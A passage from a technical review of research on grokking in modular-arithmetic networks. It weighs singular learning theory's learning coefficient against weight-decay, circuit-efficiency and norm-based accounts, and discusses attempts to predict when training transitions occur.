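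The separation avoids the problem of finding a Bayesian transition with the wrong sign. It still leaves a gap, because something has to make training favour the solution that a Bayesian would prefer. Cullen and colleagues rely on the noise from random batches for this. In their approximation, the strength of this noise is

T = η(n − B) / 2nB

where η is the learning rate, n is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. If each step uses the whole training set, B equals n and the noise is zero. Yet the transformer of Nanda and colleagues trained in exactly this way and still grokked. So did all 16 modular-addition networks in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*.

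Even with small batches, the argument is weakest during the plateau. The noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. Under squared error, these gradients are almost zero once the network fits every training sum almost perfectly, so the noise nearly vanishes just when it is supposed to move the network to the simpler solution.

Training affects which solution a network reaches as well as when it reaches it. Kaarel and Dmitry discussed the role of the optimiser, and Vaintrob reported that Adam and larger learning rates favoured generalising over memorising, even when runs with smaller learning rates were given proportionally more epochs. The lower-λ solution should also have been preferred in the seven transformers that memorised without generalising, but they had not reached it when training ended.

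## Weight decay as a simpler explanation of grokking

The estimated LLC falls as a grokking network generalises, but weight decay usually shrinks the weights over the same period. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is very easy to compute. One reader of van Wingerden's replication asked how well such crude measures would predict test loss. A commenter called Experience Machine plotted the norm. A second plot looked very similar, and the person who posted it concluded that the norm and the LLC measure more or less the same thing in this setup.

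Another commenter recalled, roughly, that a simple explanation based on regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) seemed enough to account for the training dynamics. They named Jake Mendel and Kaarel as people who had thought about it more. The commenter guessed that SLT could explain something interesting about grokking, but nothing that simpler arguments couldn't.

One commenter replied that theory gives no general reason to expect the norm and the LLC to move together, and that in another transformer the LLC falls while the norm rises. In a single ReLU neuron, for example, changing the input and output weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01 but leaves the function and the true λ unchanged. The commenter guessed that in grokking the simpler solution just happens to have smaller weights, whereas the regularisation account gives a reason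 why it should.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe two opposing pressures on a network that already gets every training sum right. Increasing all the logits still lowers the cross-entropy, but it usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

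Their minimal model has one memorising circuit and one generalising circuit, each with an adjustable strength. On training sums, both circuits add their strength to the right answer's logit. On unseen sums, the memorising circuit adds its strength to a wrong answer's logit instead. At strength 1, the generalising circuit has norm 1 and the memorising circuit has norm 2. At strength s, each norm is multiplied by s^(1/κ). Their simulation sets κ to 1.2, so the squared norms are s^(5/3) for the generalising circuit and 4s^(5/3) for the memorising one.

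Suppose the strengths have to add up to 9 and there are 113 possible answers.

| Memorising strength | Generalising strength | Total squared norm | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 155.8 | 0.014 | 9.01 |
| 0 | 9 | 38.9 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 8 | 36.0 | 0.014 | 0.037 |

The training loss is identical in all three rows, so they differ only in their weight decay penalty, which is lowest for the 8:1 mixture. When κ is 2 or more, using only the efficient circuit gives the lowest penalty.

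The generalising circuit's efficiency explains why training ends up favouring it, but the delay occurs only if that circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated this by making each circuit's strength a product of two numbers and starting one of the generalising circuit's numbers at 0.005 instead of 1. The simulated network then grokked. When the starting values were equal, test loss fell along with training loss, and when the generalising circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell. They leave open why real generalising circuits develop slowly.

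A memorising circuit has to store every new training sum, while the generalising circuit already handles the new sums. The memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, meaning that it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, became less efficient with more data, but networks dominated by the Fourier circuit did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

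This implies a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. They therefore predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if it was trained further on too small a dataset, which they call "ungrokking". To test this, they trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued on a small part of it. Although the networks had already learned every example in that part, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero when it was small enough. The drop was sharp and came at the same size for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. They also predicted that training near the critical size would sometimes produce a network that generalises only partly, which they call "semi-grokking". At least six of 200 runs showed this clearly, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy.

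The critical size is less well defined. Networks that had already generalised fell to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training sums, while a network trained from scratch reached about 70% with roughly 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept oversimplified.

The weight-norm explanation correctly predicted ungrokking, but that doesn't favour it over an explanation based on the learning coefficient, λ. By Panickssery and Vaintrob's rough figures, memorising also has a higher λ than generalising when the training set has more than 8p sums. For p = 113 that is 904 sums, which is within the range where ungrokking occurred. The match may be a coincidence, since the figures come from different networks with smaller primes, but both theories predict a critical training set size for the same reason.

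### From fixed features to changing features

Another account explains the delay without assuming that the generalising solution has smaller weights. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network first fits its training data with the features it had at random initialisation and only later changes them. In the first phase, called lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is almost linear in the change:

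f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

At first, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features, and training only finds a suitable combination of them. In the later phase, called rich training, the gradient itself changes.

Multiplying the output by a constant α controls how lazy the network is. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 1, and its output is α(w² − 1). To reach an output of 1 with α = 100, w only has to rise to 1.005, which changes the slope of the output by 0.5%. With α = 0.5, w has to rise to 1.73, which changes the slope by 73%. Kumar and colleagues found that a large α lengthened the delay and a small α removed it in several kinds of network, including the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used.

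Weight decay counteracts lazy training because it shrinks every weight, whether or not this preserves the features. In that transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 at α = 0.5 removed the grokking delay, and raising α to 1.4 then restored it. This fits the proposal that weight decay speeds up grokking by forcing the features to change, although Kumar and colleagues call their explanation of its role speculative.

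Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved part of this account for modular addition, using networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Such a network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so relabelling them makes addition no harder or easier for it. A method with fixed features would need those features to work for every relabelling at once. Unless it trains on some constant fraction of the addition table, its expected squared error is provably at least half that of always outputting zero. The theorem doesn't specify the fraction, and a large squared error doesn't strictly rule out correct answers.

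Their second result concerns networks whose features can change during training. If such a network fits its training sums by a wide enough margin and has no large weights, about p^(5/3) sums are enough for it to generalise, ignoring constants and logarithms. As p grows, that is a shrinking share of the p² sums in the table. They constructed a suitable network from Fourier waves and found in experiments that gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight reached such solutions.

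There are proofs that fixed features generalise badly from too little data and that certain solutions with learned features generalise well. There is no proof of when training leaves the lazy phase, and that timing determines the length of the delay. The evidence for transformers is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the features of a one-layer transformer barely changed until it had fitted its training data. Kumar and colleagues found that the loss of a similar transformer soon departed from the linear approximation, though it still grokked. They concluded that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

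*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines this picture with weight decay. Training first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among solutions with zero training loss towards those with smaller norm.

### Grokking while the weights grow

The most dramatic run in the original grokking study used no weight decay, so grokking doesn't always require it. Later experiments show more precisely which parts of the weight-norm explanation fail.

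Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm rose. They take this as a counterexample to circuit efficiency, because the generalising solution had the larger norm. The result shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but a rising norm during training doesn't directly show which circuit is more efficient, because efficiency compares the norms of two circuits that produce the same outputs. Varma and colleagues had already called grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their account. They suggested that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay only strengthens this tendency.

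Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why regularisation so often seems necessary. Once a network classifies every training sum correctly, it can keep lowering cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, without changing any of its answers. But the usual 32-bit number format has limited precision, so once the right logit exceeds the others by about 17, the terms for the wrong answers are lost to rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the right answer's logit gets no gradient, and learning stops before the network generalises.

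They replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, a change they call StableMax. A network with two hidden layers then grokked addition modulo 113 from 40% of the table without any regularisation, while its weight norm rose substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that only scales up the logits, and the network generalised with almost no delay. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the logits small enough for floating-point arithmetic to work. This explanation applies to cross-entropy loss but not to Kumar and colleagues' run, which used squared error.

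*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on both addition and subtraction using the Adam optimiser without weight decay. The norm rose throughout training.

Other penalties can replace weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with either a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values or one that favours low-rank weight matrices. Both produced grokking. With the first penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights increased even though the network generalised. They also proved, under assumptions about the loss near initialisation, that the later phase of training lasts for a time proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). That phase leads to generalisation only if the penalty favours a property that generalising solutions have. These results don't show that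 a network can grok modular addition when nothing in training favours some solutions over others.

Too much weight decay also prevents generalisation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 across a grid of learning rates and weight decays. In its example runs, a weight decay of 0.00003 left the network memorising, 0.00012 produced grokking, and 0.0012 made the network forget training sums it had learned. These runs also differed in learning rate, so the figures aren't thresholds for weight decay alone. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derived a similar pattern in a model simple enough to solve. Irrelevant features quickly fit the training labels, while the one useful feature grows slowly because its signal is weak. The model groks without weight decay, and strong weight decay suppresses the useful feature.

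### Holding the norm fixed

With weight decay, the weight norm follows a regular pattern. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation, and the norm was lower at generalisation in all of them. The speed at which the norm fell predicted the length of the delay, but its value at memorisation didn't. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at nearly the same norm. These results suggest that the norm has to cross a threshold before a network generalises, but they are correlations and can't show whether the change in norm causes generalisation.

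Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the table modulo 59 without fixing the norm, and it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data, but after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

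| Norm held at | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every norm, so 54.6 is not a threshold. But the delay grew exponentially with the norm over most of this range. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterwards, changed the delay by no more than about 15%, because training soon restored the usual norm. The norm's effect on the delay also largely disappeared in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output.

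This rules out the simplest version of the norm explanation, in which a network groks because its norm has fallen far enough, but it doesn't rule out circuit efficiency. At a fixed norm, an efficient circuit still produces larger logits, so moving weight to it can still lower the training loss. The lazy-to-rich account also fits, since larger weights tend to make a network lazier.

### Competing with SLT or filling its gaps

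The regularisation accounts depend on the circuit account more than they compete with it. Varma and colleagues used the Fourier description to identify networks that contained only the generalising circuit. That circuit's efficiency gives a reason why training would strengthen it, which the description of the finished algorithm does not. The lazy-to-rich account describes when features start to change, but doesn't predict that they will be Fourier waves.

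The weight-decay explanation and SLT do compete on the narrower question of why the generalising solution should win when the memorising solution also fits the training data. Varma and colleagues attribute the generalising solution's advantage to its smaller norm at equal logits, and Cullen and colleagues attribute it to its lower λ. SLT can include the norm through the constant that the prior contributes to the free energy. In the autoencoder, that constant counted against the hexagon because of its larger weights.

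But weight decay isn't always equivalent to a fixed prior. If training minimises the average loss plus (c/2)‖w‖², with c held constant, and we treat the whole sum as the loss, the free energy becomes approximately

n · [L(w) + (c/2)‖w‖²] + λ log n

The norm term now grows in proportion to n, so for large n a difference in norm outweighs a difference in λ. The penalty also removes much of the degeneracy that λ measures. The loss (w₁w₂)² has λ = 1/2, but adding any positive multiple of w₁² + w₂² raises λ to 1, the value for an ordinary quadratic minimum in two dimensions. This argument doesn't apply exactly to AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, but it suggests that the norm matters more under weight decay than a constant term would.

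The evidence is currently stronger for regularisation accounts of the dynamics of grokking than for accounts based on λ. When researchers changed the dataset size, the output scale, the penalty or the norm itself, the outcome or the delay also changed. The evidence for λ comes from measuring it while something else drives the training. A low λ could still describe what the different routes to generalisation have in common, including those where the norm rises.

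### An experiment to separate them

Truong and colleagues recorded the norm, the accuracy and the strength of the Fourier waves in the embedding, but not the LLC. Measuring the LLC in networks with a fixed norm would be the most direct test, because a constant norm can't predict a change in test loss. It would also help to measure the LLC during StableMax training without weight decay, where the norm rises during grokking, and in networks that memorise random answers while the experimenter gradually lowers their norm.

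| Run | Norm | Estimated LLC if it tracks the solution | Estimated LLC if it follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, norm held fixed | constant | falls as the network generalises | stays level |
| Addition, StableMax, no weight decay | rises | falls as the network generalises | rises |
| Random answers, norm lowered | falls | changes little | falls |

Changing the norm also changes the effect of the sampler's noise. In a network with three layers of weights and no biases, halving every weight divides the logits by eight and makes noise of a fixed size twice as large relative to the weights. The estimated LLC could change even if the network kept the same solution. Comparing checkpoints within a single run held at a fixed norm avoids most of this problem. In the other two kinds of run, the experimenter could scale the noise with the weights and repeat the estimate at several noise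 levels.

A fall in the LLC at constant norm would show that the LLC contains information the norm lacks, but not that it is a useful predictor of generalisation. To test that, researchers would train many seeds at the same norm and check whether a lower LLC midway through the plateau predicts earlier generalisation. The LLC would also have to predict this better than training loss, curvature and measures of the network's internal representations. In a comparison of 30 runs with matched norms, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found that generalisation came just after representations concentrated in fewer directions, not after a change in the norm.

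## An attempt to predict when transitions happen in both models

Neither account of grokking includes a way to calculate how long the delay will last. Nanda and colleagues could follow the growth of their circuit, but they lacked "a general notion of criticality" to predict when generalisation would happen. SLT's free energy formula ranks solutions but doesn't give a number of training steps, and the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis pairs a training transition with a sample size rather than a time. Lakkapragada tried to use free energy to predict when transitions happen, and tested one hypothesis on both small models.

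The idea comes from chemistry, where the Arrhenius law relates the speed of a reaction exponentially to an energy. Lakkapragada proposed that the number of iterations between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between those two points:

time ∝ exp(β · ΔF), where ΔF = F(before) − F(after)

The factor β stands for the combined effect of settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The free energy at each point combines the training loss with the estimated LLC.

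### Five hundred grokking runs and sixty autoencoders

For modular addition, Lakkapragada used Panickssery and Vaintrob's architecture with p = 53 and trained on 40% of the table. Training 500 networks took over seven days of continuous CPU time, and 168 of the networks grokked. Across those 168, the logarithm of the delay fell as ΔF rose. Lakkapragada called this consistent with the hypothesis, though the linear fit had a low R².

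Measurement error probably causes some of the scatter. With about 1,124 training sums, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in either LLC estimate shifts the free energy by about 70. Some of the other 332 networks might also have grokked with more training. Leaving them out removes the longest delays, which tends to flatten any real relationship. Computing F(after) requires the weights of a network that has already grokked, so even a perfect fit would explain the delay only in hindsight.

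The second experiment used 60 toy superposition models, each trained for 4,500 iterations. Lakkapragada smoothed the loss over about ten steps and counted a transition wherever the loss dropped by at least 10% of its total decrease during training. The times between consecutive transitions formed three clusters, and the fitted line sloped upwards. With a cruder method that didn't smooth the loss, the line sloped downwards, so Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

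The sampler may also have contributed to the problem. With a step size of 0.0005 and a pull of strength γ = 1, it needs about 4,000 steps to settle in directions where the loss curves only weakly, but it ran for 400.

### The direction of the slope

The signs in the hypothesis are inconsistent. Lakkapragada defines ΔF as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, but states that ΔF is negative. If grokking lowers the free energy, as the SLT account supposes, ΔF is positive.

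The negative slope is a separate problem. If β is positive, the formula makes the logarithm of the delay rise with ΔF, whichever free energy we subtract from the other, so a negative slope contradicts the formula as written. It may also contradict the hypothesis as Lakkapragada words it, that the delay is exponential in how much the free energy decreases, depending on what the plot shows.

| Quantity on the plot | Meaning of a negative slope |
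|---|---|
| Before minus after, as defined | Larger falls in free energy go with shorter delays |
| After minus before, so that a fall is negative | Larger falls go with longer delays |

The second reading matches the wording, and the first reverses it. The autoencoder's upward slope has the sign that the formula predicts, although Lakkapragada treated it as a failure to confirm the result. The modular addition result is a weak correlation, and its direction is uncertain until someone determines which difference the plots show.

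### Barrier height and free energy difference

Correcting the signs wouldn't be enough, because the energy in the Arrhenius law is the height of the barrier between the starting and final states. Paper releases a lot of energy when it burns, but a sheet can lie in a drawer for a century because it first needs enough heat to ignite.

Suppose a system sits in one well, and random noise at temperature 1 occasionally carries it over a barrier into a deeper well. The average time before it crosses is proportional to the exponential of the barrier's height, measured from the bottom of the first well.

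| Free energy at start | At the top | At the end | Total fall | Climb | Relative wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 20 |

The first two systems have the same fall in free energy, but their waits differ by a factor of about 1,100. The third has a much larger fall than the first but the same wait. The fall determines how the system divides its time between the wells in the long run, which is what SLT's ranking of solutions describes. In the first row, the climb back is 9, so the system eventually spends about 400 times as long in the lower well as in the upper one.

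Lakkapragada's correlation could still be real if runs with a larger fall also tend to have a higher or lower barrier. But the experiment didn't measure barriers, and neither slope would confirm or refute an Arrhenius law. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating barriers as future work.

A recent theorem shows where the learning coefficient does enter such a calculation. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, studied two separate regions of minimal loss joined by a single pass of height h. For small noise of temperature ε, the average time to cross is approximately

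C · ε^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) · e^(h/ε)

where d is the number of weights, λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the starting region, and C is a constant. The destination's learning coefficient doesn't appear at all, so the difference in free energy between the regions can't determine the time.

With ε = 0.01, raising the barrier by 0.1 multiplies the transition time by about 22,000, and lowering λ by 1 multiplies it by 100. The barrier dominates as ε goes to zero, but in a network where λ varies by hundreds, λ could matter just as much at realistic noise levels. A higher λ shortens the transition time, so if the memorising solution has the higher λ, as Cullen and colleagues propose, it is also easier to leave.

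*How to explain grokking* (2024), an earlier application of the same chemistry, does use the climb, which is the free energy at the top of the barrier minus that of the initial state. More training data reduces the entropy of the initial state, which raises its free energy and shortens the climb. The direction of this effect matches the finding by Power and colleagues that networks trained on less of the table took longer to generalise.

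### Barriers, saddles and slow drift

Wang and Zhu caution that applying their formula to grokking requires showing that separate regions with different test performance exist and that training behaves like their noise process. The noise in that process has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, unlike the noise from random batches.

An Arrhenius law can work very well when there is a barrier. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately created a barrier in a linear network with three layers of weights, 170 weights in total, and two features to learn. From a random start, the network learned both features in about ten epochs. When it started from weights that stronger regularisation had limited to one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second.

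They then varied the learning rate tenfold with the regularisation and batch size fixed, so only the strength of the noise changed, not the barrier. The logarithm of the escape time was almost exactly linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991). This is a much better test than comparing runs with the same settings. However, the fitted barrier was 0.15, about 50 times the height they had calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in weight space, but the calculated barrier alone would have given the wrong escape times.

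The experiment shows what happens to a trapped network, but this network doesn't ordinarily get trapped when it starts from random weights. The evidence for a barrier in grokking is disputed. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises a study that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. That study found that the number of accessible states doesn't collapse between memorising and generalising, while the training loss falls steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow pass. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) finds no agreement in the literature on what kind of transition grokking is. Batch noise can't be necessary for grokking, since some networks grok without it.

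The autoencoder may not need barriers either, since some of its plateaus could be saddle points. Suppose the loss along the downhill direction is −½κx², where x is the distance from the saddle. With small gradient steps, x grows in proportion to e^(κt). If κ = 0.01, growing from 0.001 to 1 takes about 690 units of time, and starting from 0.0001 takes about 920. The time to escape depends on the curvature and the starting point, but not on how far the loss drops afterwards.

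### Tian's account of feature emergence

The most detailed theory of how the generalising features arise uses gradient descent directly. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and squared error, and divides training into three stages. Cullen and colleagues used these stages to decide which learning coefficients to calculate, but Tian's analysis doesn't use the LLC.

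In the first stage, called lazy training, the output weights fit the training data, while the gradient reaching the hidden weights is mostly noise and barely changes them. Once the output weights have settled, the remaining gradient carries information about the right answers. When weight decay is small, the size of this gradient is proportional to it. Weight decay therefore acts as the learning rate for features, and halving it should roughly double the delay before grokking. In Tian's experiments with p = 71 and 40% of the table for training, a weight decay of 0.0002 produced grokking and a weight decay of zero didn't.

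In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns independently. Its weights w climb an energy function

E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the inputs, σ is the neuron's nonlinearity and Ỹ contains the correct answers with their average removed. The energy is high when the neuron's activation is strongly related to the answers. For squaring neurons and an odd modulus, Tian proved that every local maximum on the full addition table is a wave of a single frequency. The circuit researchers found such waves in finished networks, and this result gives a reason why training would produce them.

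Neurons begin to interact in the third stage. Those with similar activations push one another apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy function changes so that its only local maxima are at the frequencies it hasn't learned. This might explain why one-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn every frequency, a result that puzzled McCracken and colleagues.

Tian also derived how much data is needed to preserve the useful maxima. For modular addition, about p log p training sums are enough, ignoring constants, so the required share of the table shrinks as log p / p. The measured boundary between memorising and generalising followed this curve closely. Panickssery and Vaintrob's rough coefficients imply that memorising becomes more complex than generalising at 8p sums. The two thresholds concern different things, but both could be compared with the same measurements.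 Between p = 23 and p = 127, p log p grows by a factor about 54% larger than p does.

The theory also covers some grokking without weight decay. The hidden layer receives a useful gradient early in the first stage too, before the output weights fit the data. Slower fitting gives the hidden weights more time to learn from this gradient, and Tian explains the runs with plain gradient descent and StableMax this way. Starting the output weights at zero removes much of the early noise, and in Tian's tests it sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks.

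Tian seems to misreport Kumar and colleagues, citing them as finding that scaling up the output makes grokking faster. In their experiments, a larger output scale lengthened the delay. Tian does acknowledge that too large a scale can slow feature learning.

Tian didn't derive the time between stages and lists this as a limitation. The theory predicts how the delay should change with weight decay, but not how many steps it will last in a given network.

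### Forecasts from the weight norm

The closest thing to a forecast comes from the weight norm. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, treat the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights from their size at memorisation to their size after grokking:

delay ∝ log(‖w_mem‖² / ‖w_post‖²) / (learning rate × weight decay)

In the experiments, the ratio of squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the law gives a delay of roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to a constant factor. Across 293 runs on three tasks, the delay varied inversely with both the weight decay and the learning rate. At the moment of memorisation, an algorithm based on the law predicted the delay with an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds.

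Other work finds similar scaling. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives it for linear models, with an extra factor for momentum, and reports that delays in modular addition follow the prediction. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) finds that the squared norm decays nearly exponentially in small transformers, but at about a quarter of the rate its theory predicts for plain gradient descent. Its median R² of 0.97 overstates the quality of the fits, because it covers only the 39 with an R² above 0.9.

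Changing the learning rate can distinguish this slow drift from barrier crossing. If a network's delay is 10,000 steps, doubling the learning rate should cut it to about 5,000 under the norm law. Under an Arrhenius law, the same doubling halves the exponent, so if the constant in front is one step, the delay falls to 100. In the 293 runs, the delay scaled inversely with the learning rate, which favours drift.

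But the norm law can't be complete either. Its derivation includes a proof that, under weight decay, a delayed transition requires the memorising solution to have the larger norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks held at a fixed norm still grokked after a delay, even though there was no difference in norm for weight decay to reduce. The delay grew exponentially with the norm, about twice as steeply in an attention model, so researchers would have to refit the relationship for each architecture.

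| Account | What it predicts | Use of circuits | Use of the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkapragada | Delay from the change in free energy | None | Before and after the transition |
| Wang and Zhu | Time to cross a barrier | None | Starting region only |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Effect of noise on escape time | None | None |
| Tian | Data threshold and effect of weight decay | Derives the Fourier features | None |
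| Norm-separation law | Delay from the fall in weight norm | Fourier solution as the end point | None |

A better test of the Arrhenius idea would repeat Lakkapragada's modular addition runs at several learning rates and batch sizes, including a batch of the whole training set. If the delay again varied inversely with the learning rate and didn't depend on batch noise, estimating a free energy barrier probably wouldn't improve the forecast.

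## Using both methods on one larger network

Nobody appears to have published LLC estimates and measurements of the Fourier circuit from the same checkpoints of a grokking run, but researchers have made that kind of comparison in larger networks. The 2023 agenda for developmental interpretability included plans for this, and the first substantial attempt came largely from the group behind that agenda.

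### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two kinds of transformer. Both learn in context, meaning they use the earlier part of an input to predict the later part better, without changing their weights. They first released the study as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, then published it in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

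The first network has two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, and it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. The second has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. Each of its inputs lists pairs of x and y, where y is t·x plus noise and t is a hidden vector that changes from one input to the next. The network has to predict y for a new x.

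The researchers smoothed each LLC curve and marked a boundary wherever it was flat or nearly flat. They then used behavioural tests and circuit-style measurements to find what changed between boundaries.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Starts to use word order; learns common short sequences |
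| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | First half of the induction circuit starts to form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Second half forms; in-context learning improves |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero, the average answer |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
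| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many layer norm weights near the output go to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Converges |

An induction circuit continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. A head in the first layer stores which token came before each token, and a head in the second layer uses that information to find what followed A last time. The relevant first-layer heads began attending more to the preceding token in stage 3, and the second-layer heads began to find the right token in stage 4. Deleting the network's information about word order did not affect the loss until stage 2 began.

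One measurement fits the stage boundaries less well. The two sets of heads started to read and write the same directions near the beginning of stage 2, thousands of training steps before either showed its characteristic attention pattern. In modular arithmetic, the Fourier circuit also started to form well before the test loss dropped.

The stages were reproducible, with the first four appearing in all five language runs and all five appearing in each of the five regression runs. Hessian-based measures of curvature were a poor substitute for the LLC, missing three of the four stage boundaries in the regression transformer. The weight norm isn't a general substitute either, because the LLC can fall while the norm rises, as a commenter on the grokking replication had pointed out.

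### Why the coefficient fell

Regression stages 3 and 4 come closest to a circuit-level explanation of a fall in the LLC. Layer norm multiplies each dimension of the activations by a learned weight g. If d later weights read that dimension, the output depends on the d products g·w₁ to g·w_d (leaving out layer norm's bias term). While the network uses the dimension, the data can constrain all d products, which contribute at most d/2 to λ. Once g is zero, the later weights no longer affect the output, so only g is constrained, and it contributes 1/2. With 64 later weights, the contribution drops from as much as 32 to 0.5. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that the collapse may explain part of the fall. Nobody has added up these contributions and compared the total with the measured changes of −12.3 and −44.1, although the checkpoints would allow it.

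The small fall in language stage 3 has no such explanation. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the study, says that it "remains mysterious".

Like grokking, these falls are difficult to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Hoogland and colleagues expect the posterior to move, as data accumulate, to a solution with a similar loss and a lower λ, but the leading terms of the free energy formula rule out such a move. The autoencoder's plateaus sat at critical points of the loss, whereas *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* acknowledges that these transformers have no such plateaus and that their gradients never come close to vanishing. The researchers' working hypothesis is that parts of the network are at critical points for parts of the data.

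### A coefficient for each attention head

A whole-model LLC can show when a network changed but not which part of it changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two restricted versions. The weight-refined LLC holds every weight fixed except those of one component and measures how the volume of good settings for that component shrinks. The data-refined LLC replaces the training data with another distribution, such as computer code. The estimator is the same except that the sampler moves only the chosen weights and computes the loss on the chosen data.

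In the plain pentagon, the three parameters of the dropped feature together have a weight-refined λ of 0, because small changes to them don't affect the network's output. The three parameters of each stored feature have a refined λ of 3/2. Refined values can't simply be added to get the λ of the whole pentagon, since they add up to 7.5 and its λ is 7. The two numbers differ because rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, but rotating one of them alone does not.

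Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of the two-layer language transformer. They first classified the heads by other means. Some attended mainly to the current or the preceding token, and two were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harmed the prediction of multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. A clustering algorithm given only the curves of each head's weight-refined LLC over training then sorted the heads into the same types. Among second-layer heads, those that had memorised more multigrams had higher values than those that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets. The heads with lower values were therefore also simpler in the ordinary sense, which the definition of λ doesn't guarantee.

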